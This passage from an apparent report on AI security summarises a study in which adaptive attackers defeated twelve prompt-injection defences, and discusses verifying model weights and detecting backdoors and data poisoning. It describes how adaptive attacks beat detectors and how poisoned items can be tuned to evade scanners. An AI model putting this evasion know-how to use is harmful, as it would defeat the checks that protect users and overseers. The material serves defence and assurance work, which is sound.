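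The team gave its attackers plenty of computing power and let them learn from each attempt. An attack program generated a text, received a score for how well it worked, and used that score to generate a better one. More than 500 people also competed online to beat some of the defences by hand.

- Two defences try to keep the model focused on the user's request. One marks the trusted text, and the other repeats the request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.
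- MetaSecAlign trains a model on examples of attacks. The success rate rose from 2% to 96%.
- Four defences use a separate detector to screen text. Adaptive attacks beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.
- MELON runs the model twice and compares its actions. Attackers who didn't know how it worked succeeded 76% of the time, and those who did succeeded 95% of the time.

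The human attackers together succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. A developer that runs only automated tests may therefore overestimate its security.

These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the team didn't use the same tests for all of them. They also come from tests with determined attackers who had many attempts and, in some cases, could see a detector's confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

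The results for the 12 defences matter for RAND's scale, although none of the defences protects stored weights. The scale lists training on known attacks at SL2 and detection of hostile inputs at SL3, but RAND warns that such measures are less reliable than most of the others. A developer could meet the SL3 item by installing a detector and still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts to it.

Knowing how hashes and signatures work doesn't help an attacker forge a match, so he has to steal a key or replace the reference that the check uses. An assessor can list these routes and test each one. Backdoor scanners and data filters, however, depend on altered items looking unusual, and an attacker can keep adjusting his items until they look normal.

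### Evidence that nobody has altered a model

An audit can establish that a company requires two approvals and keeps logs. Showing that nobody has altered the pharmacy model over a particular period requires evidence about that model's files.

Suppose two people approve the finished weights on 1 March and store the hash where nobody who can change the weights can reach it. If the weights in GPU memory match that hash on 1 October, they are the approved ones. But the match doesn't show which weights were running in June, because someone could have installed an altered copy for a week and then restored the original. To cover the whole period, the company needs frequent checks and a log that nobody can edit, though it could still miss a change that lasts less than the interval between checks. It needs the same evidence for everything else that affects the answers, including the system prompt,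 chat template, steering vectors and serving software.

The company can say much less about the time before 1 March, when it had no fixed hash to compare with. Signed records and reruns of training segments can show that the approved process ran, but not that the data was free of poisoned web pages. For that, the company has to rely on tests for hidden behaviour.

The value of a clean result depends on how often the test catches an attacker who prepared for it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody planted a backdoor, and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 95% of backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.3%. If attackers who know the test evade it 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 4.8%. A certificate that the company performs such a test would look the same in both cases.

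A well-supported claim would therefore be narrow. The pharmacy company might say that its weights, prompt and serving software matched the approved versions at every hourly check between 1 March and 1 October. It would also state that a false match would require control of either the checking software or the stored reference hashes, and name the people with access to each. An auditor could test that claim by changing a file without warning and seeing whether the next hourly check detects it.
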